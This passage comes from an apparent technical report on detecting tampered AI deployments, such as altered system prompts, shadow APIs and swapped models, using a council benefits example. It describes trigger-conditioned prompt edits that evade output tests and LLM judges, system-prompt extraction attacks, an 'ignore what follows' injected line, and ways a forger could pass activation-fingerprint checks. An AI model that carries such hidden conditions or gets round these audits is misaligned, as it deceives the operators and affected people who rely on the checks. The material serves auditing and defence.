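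The researchers first looked at code from papers at two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for those APIs' addresses and repeated the search until they found no new services. They identified 17 services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

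Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. They used LLMmap, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) did not match the advertised model, and another three matched it but gave answers unusually far from those of the official version.

Test error is unlikely to explain most of the 11 failures. On a smaller set of endpoints where the researchers knew which model was running, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints. A failure did not always indicate a cheaper or weaker model. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, while another matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

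All three shadow APIs appeared to supply the correct model when a customer paid for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% for Google's official API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have disabled or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. They also point out that LLMmap is not designed to detect shortened input or "silent prompt preprocessing", meaning changes to the prompt before it reaches the model.

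The audit measured model identity and behaviour, so it does not estimate how often resellers alter instructions. It also excluded gateways that use the customer's own credentials and routing services that disclose their routes. Its figures therefore do not apply to a gateway like the one in the council example.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers archive raw responses along with the endpoint's address, model identifier, response time, token counts and token probabilities. A customer who is concerned about instructions should also save the full request. If the customer used a shadow API, the saved request would prove what the customer sent, but the service could still have changed the text or passed it to a different model.

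## What a system's outputs reveal about changed instructions

When the records are incomplete, an investigator can still run an output test, which uses only the system's answers to check whether the instructions changed. Outsiders can run one on a commercial chatbot without the operator's cooperation, and an operator can run one on a hosted model whose provider may add its own text to the prompt.

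### Comparing two sets of answers

Most chatbots word their answers differently each time, so a difference between one answer on Monday and one on Tuesday means little. The tester has to find out whether the difference exceeds the model's ordinary variation. Kröger and Barkett do this with a permutation test. They adapted it from Prompt Detective, a method that Levin and colleagues developed in 2025 to check whether someone else's service was running on a copied prompt. It has five steps:

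1. Choose some questions and ask each of them k times under both conditions, for example before and after a suspected edit.
2. Convert every answer to an embedding, a long list of numbers from a separate language model. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Average the embeddings in each group and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages. This score is 1 if the averages point in the same direction, and lower the more they diverge.
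4. For each question, pool the 2k answers, shuffle them, and deal them into two new groups of k. Compute the similarity again, and repeat the whole step many times.
5. Count the shuffles in which the similarity was as low as the real one, or lower. Their share of all shuffles is the p-value. If it is below a threshold, here 0.05, conclude that the prompts differ.

If the edit had no effect, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the real grouping should look like one of the shuffled ones. If the tester makes 1,000 shuffles and only three show similarity between the two groups as low as in the real grouping, the p-value is 0.003, and ordinary variation is an unlikely explanation. If 400 of the 1,000 were that low, the p-value would be 0.4 and the result would be "insufficient evidence". The prompts could still differ in that case, because the tester may have asked too few questions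 or the wrong ones.

The tester shuffles within each question because answers about school prayer and gun ownership would differ even without the edit. Shuffling across questions would give some groups more of one topic by chance, and this extra variation could hide the effect of the edit.

Kröger and Barkett tried the method on short, neutral prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant." In one experiment, they appended a sentence that gave the model a religious outlook. In another, they added instructions to sympathise with a conspiracy theory but express that sympathy only indirectly. They asked five general questions in each experiment. The political questions did not touch on the conspiracy theory; one was about the government's role in addressing economic inequality. A further experiment compared the Grok 4 prompt from xAI's public repository with a version they had rewritten to favour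 a conservative Christian worldview.

Some pairs contained the same prompt twice, as controls. The planned share of controls was 25%, and the share in the reported results ranges from 23% to 38%.

| Experiment | Model | Altered pairs detected | Unchanged pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
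| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Accuracy on the short prompts ranged from 0.95 to 1.00, and all 50 Grok verdicts were correct. A threshold of 0.05 allows about one false alarm in every 20 unchanged pairs, so five in 196 is not concerning.

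All 37 altered comparisons used the same rewritten prompt, so the Grok result shows only that the test reliably detects that particular rewrite. The rewrite was also extensive. The researchers added an instruction about traditional values and reworked four others, then asked questions about values. They did not test an edit to one number in a long prompt, which would be much harder to detect.

### Limits of the permutation test

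A positive result shows only that the answers changed, and an investigator usually wants to know more than that. Kröger and Barkett point out, citing experiments by Levin and colleagues, that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. Correcting the spelling in the council's prompt could therefore give the same positive result as reversing a rule.

The test also works only if the model stays the same. If the provider updates the model between the two samples, the answers may change even though the prompt has not. A tester can request a specific model version, but usually has to trust the provider that the version is unchanged.

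A tester who checks once a day at the 0.05 threshold should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 365 tests, the new threshold is about 0.00014. A thousand shuffles are too few to measure a p-value that small, so the tester needs many more. The stricter threshold also makes small changes easier to miss.

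Finally, the tester needs answers from before the change. Someone who started sampling the council's assistant after the complaint would see only answers produced under the restored wording of version 14, so every comparison from then on would correctly show no difference.

### Smaller and subtler changes

Changes can also be detected without embeddings. In *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues compared simple features of the text, such as the number of words, the share of long words, and a score for positive or negative sentiment. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of Monday's answers but only 50% of Tuesday's are under 100 words, the gap at that point is 10 percentage points. From the largest gap, the test calculates the probability of finding one at least that large if nothing had changed.

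To test how small a difference they could detect, the researchers mixed texts from two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, in slightly different proportions. With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count alone distinguished 97% of the pairs whose proportions differed by 3%, but none that differed by 2%. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished 84% of the pairs at 2% and none at 1%. These mixtures resemble the effect of a prompt edit that changes only a small share of answers, although detection would also depend on how much each answer changed. The results suggest that an edit altering one answer in a hundred could go undetected even in a very large sample.

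Dima and colleagues also tested changes to a system prompt. Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote 3,000 fictional book reviews under the original prompt and 3,000 under each of two versions with an added line. The line began with an instruction to ignore what followed, then described the model as either "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" or the brightest and happiest. The researchers' sample reviews look much alike, and a reader would struggle to tell which prompt produced each one. But the sentiment scores under both altered prompts differed clearly from those under the original, with p-values below 10⁻²⁴.

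Average sentiment fell from 0.584 to 0.420 with the dark line and, oddly, to 0.480 with the happy one. An investigator with only the reviews could have established that something had changed, but would probably have guessed wrong about what the happy line said.

### Asking the model for its instructions

Users exposed the February 2025 edit to Grok's instructions partly by asking the chatbot about them, so a direct question sometimes reveals a change. Several 2026 studies measure the accuracy of copies of instructions obtained this way, and their findings differ a good deal.

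In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported extracting prompts from all 41 commercial models they tested. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced text with an average similarity of at least 0.7. They acknowledge that for models without a public prompt, this score measures agreement between attempts, not accuracy. By their classification, 2% of the recovered prompts were verbatim, 29% were detailed paraphrases, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

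Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one in several attempts. Also, 23 of the 41 were open models, which the researchers reached through a general-purpose API. A model used that way may have no hidden prompt. If it has none, a consistent description of its "instructions" would reflect its training.

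Zheng and colleagues checked their copies against the true text where it was known. Similarity was 0.89 for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose prompt xAI publishes. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 in a controlled test on four models without special defences, and averaged 0.70 across five coding and search assistants.

A similarity of 0.7 is hard for an investigator to interpret. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a related measure, BERTScore. The original prompt told an assistant to read a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that told it to refuse all three tasks scored 96.7 out of 100, while a broadly accurate version in a different format scored 86.5. Embedding similarity also reduces a whole text to one number. In the council's case, a couple of words in a long prompt could determine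 whether the system refers a claim or refuses it.

Li and colleagues counted how many of a prompt's key terms, such as the names of tools and the constraints on the model, appeared in a recovered copy. They tested GPT-4o with 150 prompts, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. Asking the model directly recovered about 17% of the key terms on average, and their own method, which did best, recovered about 31%. In a preliminary test, accuracy fell as prompts became longer and more structured. It also fell when the researchers hid everything except the final answer, as many commercial products do.

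The copies that enthusiasts collect online can be much better than this. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) covers 407 leaked, reconstructed or published prompts, including five Claude prompts with both an official and a leaked version. For four of the five, the leaked copy contained between 76% and 94% of the overlapping five-word runs in the official text. For the fifth, Sonnet 4.6, it contained only 38%.

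This is decent evidence that leaked copies can preserve wording, but five pairs from one company are a small sample, and collectors presumably keep their best copies. Some of the mismatch may come from comparing versions with different dates, since Anthropic revises its prompts. The leaked files were on average 6.6 times as long as the official ones, and the comparison does not cover the additional text. Patsakis and colleagues say they could not verify whether the leaked prompts in their collection were accurate, complete or correctly dated.

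An extracted copy is most useful when it contains a distinctive rule that is missing from the log. If the model repeats that rule in the same words in several new conversations, the operator needs to explain why the log lacks it. A rule that is in the log but not in the copy is much weaker evidence, because most copies are incomplete. Extraction only works on the current prompt, so anyone who questioned the council's assistant after 17:00 could at best have got the restored version.

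### How many answers a test needs

Better questions and statistics improve an output test only up to a limit. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about where that limit lies.

Let A be the original system and B the altered one. For a given input, their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of answers. If A refers a claim to a caseworker 90% of the time, B does so 85% of the time, and both otherwise refuse it, the distance between their decisions is 0.05. The output shift, ε, is the average of this distance over the inputs the tester draws from.

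A test's advantage is the probability that it reports tampering when B is running, minus the probability that it does so when A is running. A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and a coin toss has 0. By the first part of the theorem, no test on outputs can have an advantage greater than Nε with N independent samples.

Answers from A and B can be paired so that the two answers in a pair differ with a probability of only ε. The chance of any difference among N pairs is then at most Nε. If no pair differs, a test has the same data in both cases and gives the same result, so its detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most Nε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 answers, for instance, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the change at most 15% of the time. If ε = 0, the detection rate cannot exceed the false alarm rate for any number of answers.

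The second part gives a number of samples that is enough. If ε is above zero, there is some set of answers whose probability differs by at least ε between the two systems. The tester counts how often answers from that set occur and checks whether the frequency is closer to A's rate or B's. To keep the probability of error to at most δ, it is enough to take

N ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ).

With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 3.69. A shift of ε = 0.1 then requires 200 × 3.69, or about 740 samples. A shift a tenth that size, ε = 0.01, requires 20,000 × 3.69, or about 74,000 samples, which is 100 times as many.

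This calculation assumes that the tester knows which answers to count and how often each system gives them. An investigator who suspects a change but doesn't know what it is would have to search for the right set of answers, and may need more data. The formula covers the worst case, and some changes with the same ε are far easier to detect. Take two changes with ε = 0.01. If B gives 1% of its answers in a form that A never uses, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the change instead raises the refusal rate from 50% to 51%, the tester needs roughly 27,000 samples for the same reliability.

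The choice of inputs matters even more. Suppose one heating grant claim in 100 is above the savings limit. On randomly chosen claims, the edit to version 14 has an ε of about 0.01, because the outputs for the other 99 do not change. On claims above the limit, nearly every referral becomes a refusal, so ε is close to 1 and a few test claims would reveal the edit. The theorem therefore limits what a tester can learn from a given source of inputs, but a tester who can guess what changed can choose a better source. The theorem applies only to tests on outputs, so it does not cover tests that run the model's weights on the logged input.

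### Experiments with altered systems

Su and colleagues also built DIB-Bench, a set of experiments on whether evaluators notice that someone has altered a system. The researchers ran 120 made-up tasks on the original system and on six altered versions. Each altered version changed one of the system's six components: the model, the system prompt, the tools, document retrieval, the supporting software, or the code that processes the model's output. The tasks covered factual questions, policy decisions, tool choice, protection of secrets, and "canary" probes. Nine runs, with three pairs of models and three random seeds, gave 7,560 scored examples.

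Several evaluators then scored the answers. Some applied fixed rules, and the others were the language models Qwen3-8B (an open model) and GPT-5-nano (a small commercial model from OpenAI). The figures below are the percentages of answers that each evaluator accepted.

| Evaluator | Original system | Altered system prompt | Average of all six alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6 | 95.3 | 88.6 |
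| Strict rules | 85.4 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9 | 99.4 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.7 | 99.4 | 94.1 |

The figures from Su and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering. Acceptance of altered systems rises from 88.6% under the standard rules to 94.1% with GPT-5-nano, but the language models also accepted more answers from the original system, so part of the rise is leniency. The gap in acceptance between the original and altered systems is 9.0 percentage points for the standard rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. By that measure, Qwen3-8B distinguished the systems slightly better than the rules did, and only GPT-5-nano did worse. GPT-5-nano ran with minimal reasoning effort, so the result may not carry over to the strongest judges available.

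More importantly, these judges were assessing the quality of each answer, so a good judge should accept a correct answer even from an altered system. The change to the supporting software barely affected the answers, 97.4% of which passed under the standard rules, compared with 97.6% for the original system.

Su and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano directly whether an answer seemed to come from a system that departed from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of answers from the original system and 52.6% of those from the system with the altered prompt, so this method did not help distinguish the two systems.

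The standard rules did detect tampering when the tasks happened to test the behaviour that had changed. The altered output processing passed none of the tasks about secrets, none of the canary probes and only 44% of the policy tasks. Acceptance of the altered tools fell to 64% on the tasks about choosing a tool.

The researchers found much the same on public benchmarks. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, the original system solved 27.7% and the altered ones averaged 27.6%. Replacing the model with a much smaller one was easier to notice. In a simulated banking exercise with 16 tasks, the original system completed 43.8%, the system with the altered prompt 50.0%, and the smaller model 25.0%.

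### Edits that apply only to certain inputs

The most worrying experiment added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to misbehave only if the user's message contained a particular trigger. None of the ordinary test tasks contained the trigger.

On those tasks, the altered version of Qwen2.5-7B made the same decisions as the original every time, and both gave harmful answers 13.3% of the time. Su and colleagues then gave the altered systems 58 further tasks that did contain the trigger. The share of harmful answers was 48% for Llama-3.1-8B, 81% for Qwen2.5-7B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. The 81% for Qwen2.5-7B is far above its 13.3% on the ordinary tasks, though that is only a rough baseline because the triggered tasks were all about policy and secrets.

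The researchers suggest that more capable models follow a hidden condition more reliably. That is plausible, but three models from two families are weak evidence for a trend.

They also treat the Qwen2.5-7B result as a real case of ε = 0, which no output test could detect without the trigger. The evidence does not establish this, for several reasons:

- Finding no differences in 120 tasks is compatible with a small rate of differences. If the tasks are a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 2.5% at the usual 95% confidence level.
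- The comparison was between decisions, such as allowing or denying a request. Two answers can reach the same decision in different words, and the shift in the theorem covers the whole answer.
- The models used greedy decoding, which means they always chose the most probable next token. This hides any change in the probabilities that is too small to alter the first choice. With ordinary random sampling, such a change could show up in a large enough set of answers.

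Across all three models, decisions matched on at least 96.6% of the tasks. A 96.6% match means about four differences in 120 tasks, and a tester who had kept the original answers could have found them by comparing the two sets task by task.

The practical danger remains when ε is small but not zero. If the trigger occurs in one message in 10,000, a tester who draws messages at random will need to draw 10,000 on average to find the first one that contains it. Someone could edit the instructions so that the council's assistant refuses claims from a single street, and routine tests would be very unlikely to include an address on that street.

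### Comparing components instead of answers

Su and colleagues recommend that evaluators also compare a deployed system's declared manifest, which lists its components and the hash of each, with a manifest from the running system. Any difference reveals a change, even if the change has not affected any answers. In DIB-Bench, this comparison detected all six types of tampering and identified the altered component. It also detected the conditional edit.

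The score was perfect because each type of tampering tested altered a component whose hash was in the manifest. Su and colleagues recognise this and also tested changes to components that the manifest omitted, including the chat template and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Changing the temperature altered 33.3% of outputs and adding an instruction through the chat template altered 77.5%, but the manifests still matched. When the researchers put the conditional edit in the chat template, neither the manifest comparison nor the ordinary tasks detected it, and 86.2% of the triggered answers were harmful.

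They recommend adding the chat template, or the complete resolved prompt, to the manifest. A single declared hash cannot match all of the council's resolved prompts, so the evaluator would have to work out the expected text for each request from the template and the claimant's details.

A manifest comparison also flags harmless edits. Rewording the system prompt without changing its meaning produced a mismatch, as did a minor software update, although all the decisions stayed the same. Someone then has to judge whether the difference matters, which is possible only if the operator has kept both versions.

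The comparison also depends on the manifest being accurate. The experiments do not cover an attacker who can forge it. The researchers ran the open models on their own computer and could hash whatever they liked, but a customer of a hosted model has no such access. For that customer, the manifest is a statement by the provider, only as reliable as the provider and the method used to produce it.

### How the two sets of results fit together

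Kröger and Barkett detected nearly all their prompt edits from the answers alone, using a permutation test to check whether two collections of answers differed. In DIB-Bench, the two language models that acted as judges accepted 89.3% and 94.1% of the answers from altered systems. These findings are compatible because the judges had no collection of earlier answers to compare against. They mostly assessed whether each answer was acceptable by itself, and a changed prompt can still produce acceptable answers.

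The edits also differed. Kröger and Barkett gave the model a worldview and asked questions whose answers it would influence, so ε was large on those questions. Su and colleagues designed their conditional edit to affect the ordinary tasks as little as possible. DIB-Bench did not include a permutation test, which might well have detected the plain edit to the system prompt but could hardly have detected the conditional one without a question containing the trigger. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem.

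An operator's simplest precaution is to send a fixed set of test cases at regular intervals and keep the dated answers. The council could submit a few invented claims every hour, including some just above and just below the savings limit. The answers to claims above the limit would have changed from referrals to refusals at the first check after 09:00, and back to referrals at the first check after 17:00. These tests would catch mistakes and crude tampering, but not an edit by someone who knew which claims were tests.

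Even without test claims, the council's own decisions from that Tuesday are a sample of outputs. Suppose the assistant received 60 claims above the limit in the surrounding fortnight and referred them all, then received six between 09:00 and 17:00 and refused them all. If the time of the decision made no difference, the chance of all six refusals falling in that window would be about one in 91 million. The investigator would have chosen the window after seeing the refusals, which weakens the figure, but not nearly enough to make chance a reasonable explanation. The woman with £12,000 in savings would have good evidence that the system treated her claim differently from others like it. The pattern would not show whether the cause was the stored prompt, the settings table, a gateway or the model.

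## Replaying a logged decision with the model

The pattern of refusals on that Tuesday suggests that the council's assistant behaved differently for eight hours, but it does not explain any one letter. An investigator with access to the model can test a single letter with a replay, running the model again on the logged input to see whether that input accounts for the logged output. Unlike an output test, a replay uses the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to text.

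### Scoring one answer under two prompts

A language model produces text one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability before the software picks one. To replay a decision, the investigator feeds in the logged prompt, the claim and the logged answer, and reads off the probability of each token in the answer, given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. This is faster than generating the answer because a model can process finished text in one pass, often with three to five times the throughput, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR*.

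The product of hundreds of probabilities is tiny, so it is easier to add their logarithms. The unit for natural logarithms is the nat. If two log probabilities differ by one nat, one probability is e (about 2.72) times the other.

The total for a single prompt is hard to interpret because some texts are less predictable than others. For instance, a correctly generated list of random numbers has a lower probability than a list of consecutive numbers. Comparing the totals for two prompts on the same answer largely avoids this problem.

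Suppose the council kept the full refusal letter from 11:20, which is 300 tokens long, but no hash of the prompt. The store holds the restored wording of version 14, with an instruction to refer such claims to a caseworker. A draft with an instruction to refuse them turns up in an email. The investigator scores the letter under both prompts and finds that its log-probability is higher under the draft by an average of 0.05 nats per token, or about 5% in probability. The total difference is 300 × 0.05 = 15 nats, so the letter is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as probable under the draft as under the stored wording.

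This figure is a likelihood ratio, not the odds that someone used the draft. An investigator who first put those odds at one in a million should now put them at about 3.3 to one in favour. The 15 nats are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the letter. The greeting and the standard paragraphs would be about equally probable under both prompts, so a few words announcing the refusal might account for nearly all of the difference.

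The rival wording must not be built from the letter itself, because a prompt that told the model to send exactly this letter, followed by the text, would make the letter far more probable than any ordinary prompt would. If the rival was fixed in advance and the stored wording was in use, the chance of a ratio of R or more in the rival's favour is at most 1/R, because the ratio averages no more than 1 over all the answers the stored wording could produce. Someone who tried 1,000 old drafts would therefore have at most a 0.03% chance of reaching a ratio of 3.3 million by accident.

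An answer that is equally likely under both prompts gives no evidence about which one the system used. For example, an approval letter to a claimant with £4,000 in savings might be equally likely under either wording. The difference in log probability would then be zero nats per token and the likelihood ratio would be 1, however long the letter was.

An improbable answer can also be bad luck. Suppose the software refuses one in every 1,000 claims above the limit under the restored wording, and 950 in every 1,000 under the draft. A refusal is then 950 times as likely under the draft. But if the council had handled 5,000 such claims under the correct wording, it would still have refused about five, and those five people would be among the most likely to complain. To rule out bad luck, the investigator needs to know how the software made its random choices.

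### Why a rerun may not repeat the answer

It would be simpler to run the model again and check whether it writes the same letter. But random sampling can change the answer, and answers can vary even when the software always picks the most probable token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment, published by Thinking Machines Lab, in which a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 such runs on the same input.

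Replaying a decision can give a different output because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With rounding to three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model performs billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of graphics processor (GPU), the software, and how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. In some models, the other requests can also affect which parts of the network process a token. These differences usually don't matter, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ.

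Operators can remove this variation by fixing the conditions. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a system that fixes the GPU type, driver, software package, random seed and order of additions. They ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, for a total of 10,000 runs. They hashed the prompt, the output tokens and the logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens), and all the hashes matched. This is the developers' own test, but it is good evidence that exact repetition is possible on fixed hardware.

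No hashes matched between H100s and the older A100s, but every word of the answers could still have been the same. The hash covered the logits, which differed by about one part in ten million, and even a difference that small would change the hash.

Including the logits makes a matching hash much stronger evidence that the logged prompt was used. If the council logged only the word "refer", a rerun might give "refer" under several different prompts, but the logits would almost certainly differ. But the council would have to set this up before the disputed decision and keep a machine of the same type for later checks.

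### Repeating the random draw

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR for cases where the investigator's machine does not match the original exactly. The method relies on the random seed, a number that determines every random value the software draws. Someone who knows the seed and the sampling method can recreate the draw.

Many systems use a method called Gumbel-Max sampling. For each possible token, the software draws a random value from a particular distribution, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. The investigator recreates the random values from the seed, computes the logits by running the logged text through the model, and finds the token that should have won. The score for each position is

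score = (winning token's total) − (logged token's total).

If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero. A small positive score may be due to rounding, but a large one suggests that the original run differed from the replay in some way.

The table below gives invented figures for the word that decides the claim. At a temperature of 1, the logits correspond to a refusal about 0.1% of the time under the stored wording and about 95% of the time under the draft.

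| Word | Random value from the seed | Logit, stored wording | Total, stored wording | Logit, draft | Total, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refer | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| refuse | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

The logged decision is "refuse", which scores 5.3 under the stored wording and zero under the draft. A refusal was possible under the stored wording, but the random draw from this seed would not have produced one, so the seed largely rules out bad luck as the explanation.

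In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between the original run and the check. When Llama 3.1 8B ran as specified, fewer than one token in 100,000 had a measurable score above 4.6, even on different hardware. These figures exclude tokens that the software's filter against unlikely words should have ruled out. Rounding can push a borderline token across that filter, which happened to about one token in 2,000. A 300-token letter would have roughly a 14% chance of containing such a token, so one apparently impossible word does not prove tampering.

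The researchers mainly tested how well average scores reveal cheaper or faulty versions of a model. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR almost perfectly distinguished a model from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. Subtler compression typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A single letter may therefore be too short to reveal a small technical difference, especially since more than 95% of tokens often still match.

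Averaging the scores could also hide a changed instruction that affects only a few words. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated a fault that affected 1% of tokens. Averaging failed to detect one version of the fault, but a rule that counted only the largest scores detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

The controlled experiments on Token-DiFR changed the numerical precision, temperature, seed and other sampling behaviour, but none changed a prompt. The evidence that Token-DiFR would expose a changed instruction is therefore mostly indirect. The exception is a small audit of commercial services in which two providers turned out to be using an older system prompt.

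Without the seed, an investigator can use the average log probability of the answer instead. Karvonen and colleagues found that this needs about five to ten times as much text as the seed-based method to detect some changes, such as compressed weights. It is also easier to evade, because a provider can adjust the temperature until the average looks normal. If the system always picks the most probable token, no seed is needed and the two methods perform similarly.

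### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

An operator can also save the model's activations as evidence. These are the thousands of numbers that each layer produces while the model processes text. They depend on the whole input, including the system prompt, so they can differ between two prompts even when the answer is the same. Saving them all takes a lot of space. For Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer alone produces about 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens.

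Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, reduce this to 258 bytes. Their method works as follows:

1. Once every 32 tokens, take the activations from the last layer and select the 128 largest. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
2. Treat each selected value as a point, with its position in the layer as x and its size as y.
3. Find the polynomial that passes through all 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, which makes 256 bytes. The modulus takes up the other two.
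4. To check the record later, run the logged text through the model, select the 128 largest activations again and compare them with the values from the polynomial.

The comparison allows for rounding differences. Computers store these numbers in two parts, an exponent that gives the rough size and a mantissa that gives the digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree. For the council's 300-token letter, the whole record would take less than three kilobytes.

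Ong and colleagues tested the method on altered prompts by generating answers with an extra system prompt and then checking the records without that prompt. The table gives the smallest number of mismatches for each prompt, from the case that came closest to escaping detection.

| Added system prompt | Length | Fewest mismatched exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a brand of vitamins when users ask about health | Several sentences | 95 |
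| Avoid opinions about homelessness or poverty | One sentence | 74 |
| Always praise tacos | Three words | 67 |

All three figures are far above the threshold of 38. When Ong and colleagues changed only the hardware or software, they never found more than 28 mismatches. The taco result is particularly encouraging because the instruction was so short. But they do not say how many questions they used for this test, and each alteration added a whole new instruction. They did not test a change to one number in a long prompt, such as the council's savings limit, and they acknowledge that minor prompt edits are much harder to detect.

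Karvonen and colleagues object, more basically, that a matching activation fingerprint shows only that the text and the activations are consistent. Suppose someone at the council wrote a refusal letter by hand. They could run the stored prompt and the letter through the real model, save the resulting fingerprint, and file all three together. The record would pass the check even though the model never wrote the letter. Ong and colleagues concede that a provider could similarly write the answer with a cheaper model and use the advertised model only to compute the fingerprints.

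A check based on the seed makes forgery much harder, because the letter must also contain the tokens the seeded draw would have picked. A handwritten letter would almost certainly fail. But the seed must be fixed before the model answers. If the forger can choose it afterwards, and the stored wording produces a refusal once in 1,000 runs, they would need to try about 1,000 seeds on average to get a genuine refusal. The council could prevent this by deriving each seed from the claim's reference number under a published rule.

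Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of check where confidence matters most. They also propose their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy but shares TOPLOC's weakness against handwritten text.

### Checks that do not require a full rerun

TOPLOC and Token-DiFR both require the investigator to run the model, which can take expensive hardware. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that avoids this. When the provider answers a request, it also publishes a commitment, a short value that prevents the provider from later substituting different activations. The customer then chooses some layers to inspect, and the provider reveals values from those layers with proofs that they match the commitment. The customer recalculates a sample of these values from the model's published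 weights. For Llama 2 13B, this added 0.97% to the provider's time, and the customer's check took 0.12% as long as generating the answer.

In tests by Baser and colleagues, the method detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. The gap was widest for subtle changes to prompts. However, the researchers designed these attacks to leave the last layer, the only one TOPLOC examines, almost unchanged. Someone making an ordinary prompt edit would not do this, so the comparison probably understates how well TOPLOC would detect such edits.

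Baser and colleagues say their method does not prove that the whole calculation was correct, because the customer checks only a sample. They also say the commitment checks do not establish provenance. A provider could still commit to an altered calculation, and the customer would have to find the discrepancy in the sample.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) suggests random audits for models with secret weights. The provider publishes a commitment to its model and, with each answer, a commitment to the logits. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and, after receiving the answers, asks the provider to prove how it produced them. The provider reruns each request at higher precision and proves how far the original logits were from the new ones. The scheme reduces everyday throughput by at most about 1%, although rerunning an audited request took 400 to 900 times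 as long as answering it.

This design is suited to catching a provider that cheats regularly to save money. Guo and colleagues assume cheating on at least 10% of requests. Their test can be weak on a single request, catching as few as 1.3% of the answers from one model running at reduced precision, so the audits rely on thousands of requests. The researchers tested substituted models and reduced precision, but not altered prompts. They also exclude attacks that raise the provider's costs, which a hidden system prompt usually does by making the input longer. Random audits would therefore not settle the dispute over the 11:20 refusal, especially if the council rather than the provider had changed the prompt.

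A zero-knowledge proof would give a stronger guarantee. It shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret parts. In principle, a provider could use one to prove that its model gave a certain answer to a certain input while keeping the model's weights private. If that input included the logged prompt, the proof would cover the prompt too.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. Published figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, are 986 seconds to prepare the commitment and 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B. Karvonen and colleagues count the 803 seconds as proving time, as do Baser and colleagues, who give 3.95 seconds for the check. Ong and colleagues count the 803 seconds as checking time. At these rates, a separate proof for each token of a 300-token letter would take about six days. A proof of one pass over the finished letter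 might take only half an hour, though it would also have to cover the random choices.

These figures may be out of date, but Alves and colleagues still reported in 2026 that proving a full pass takes "minutes to hours". Guo and colleagues write that existing systems work only with whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern GPUs. For most providers, a proof would therefore describe a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the answer.

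### Who can run a replay

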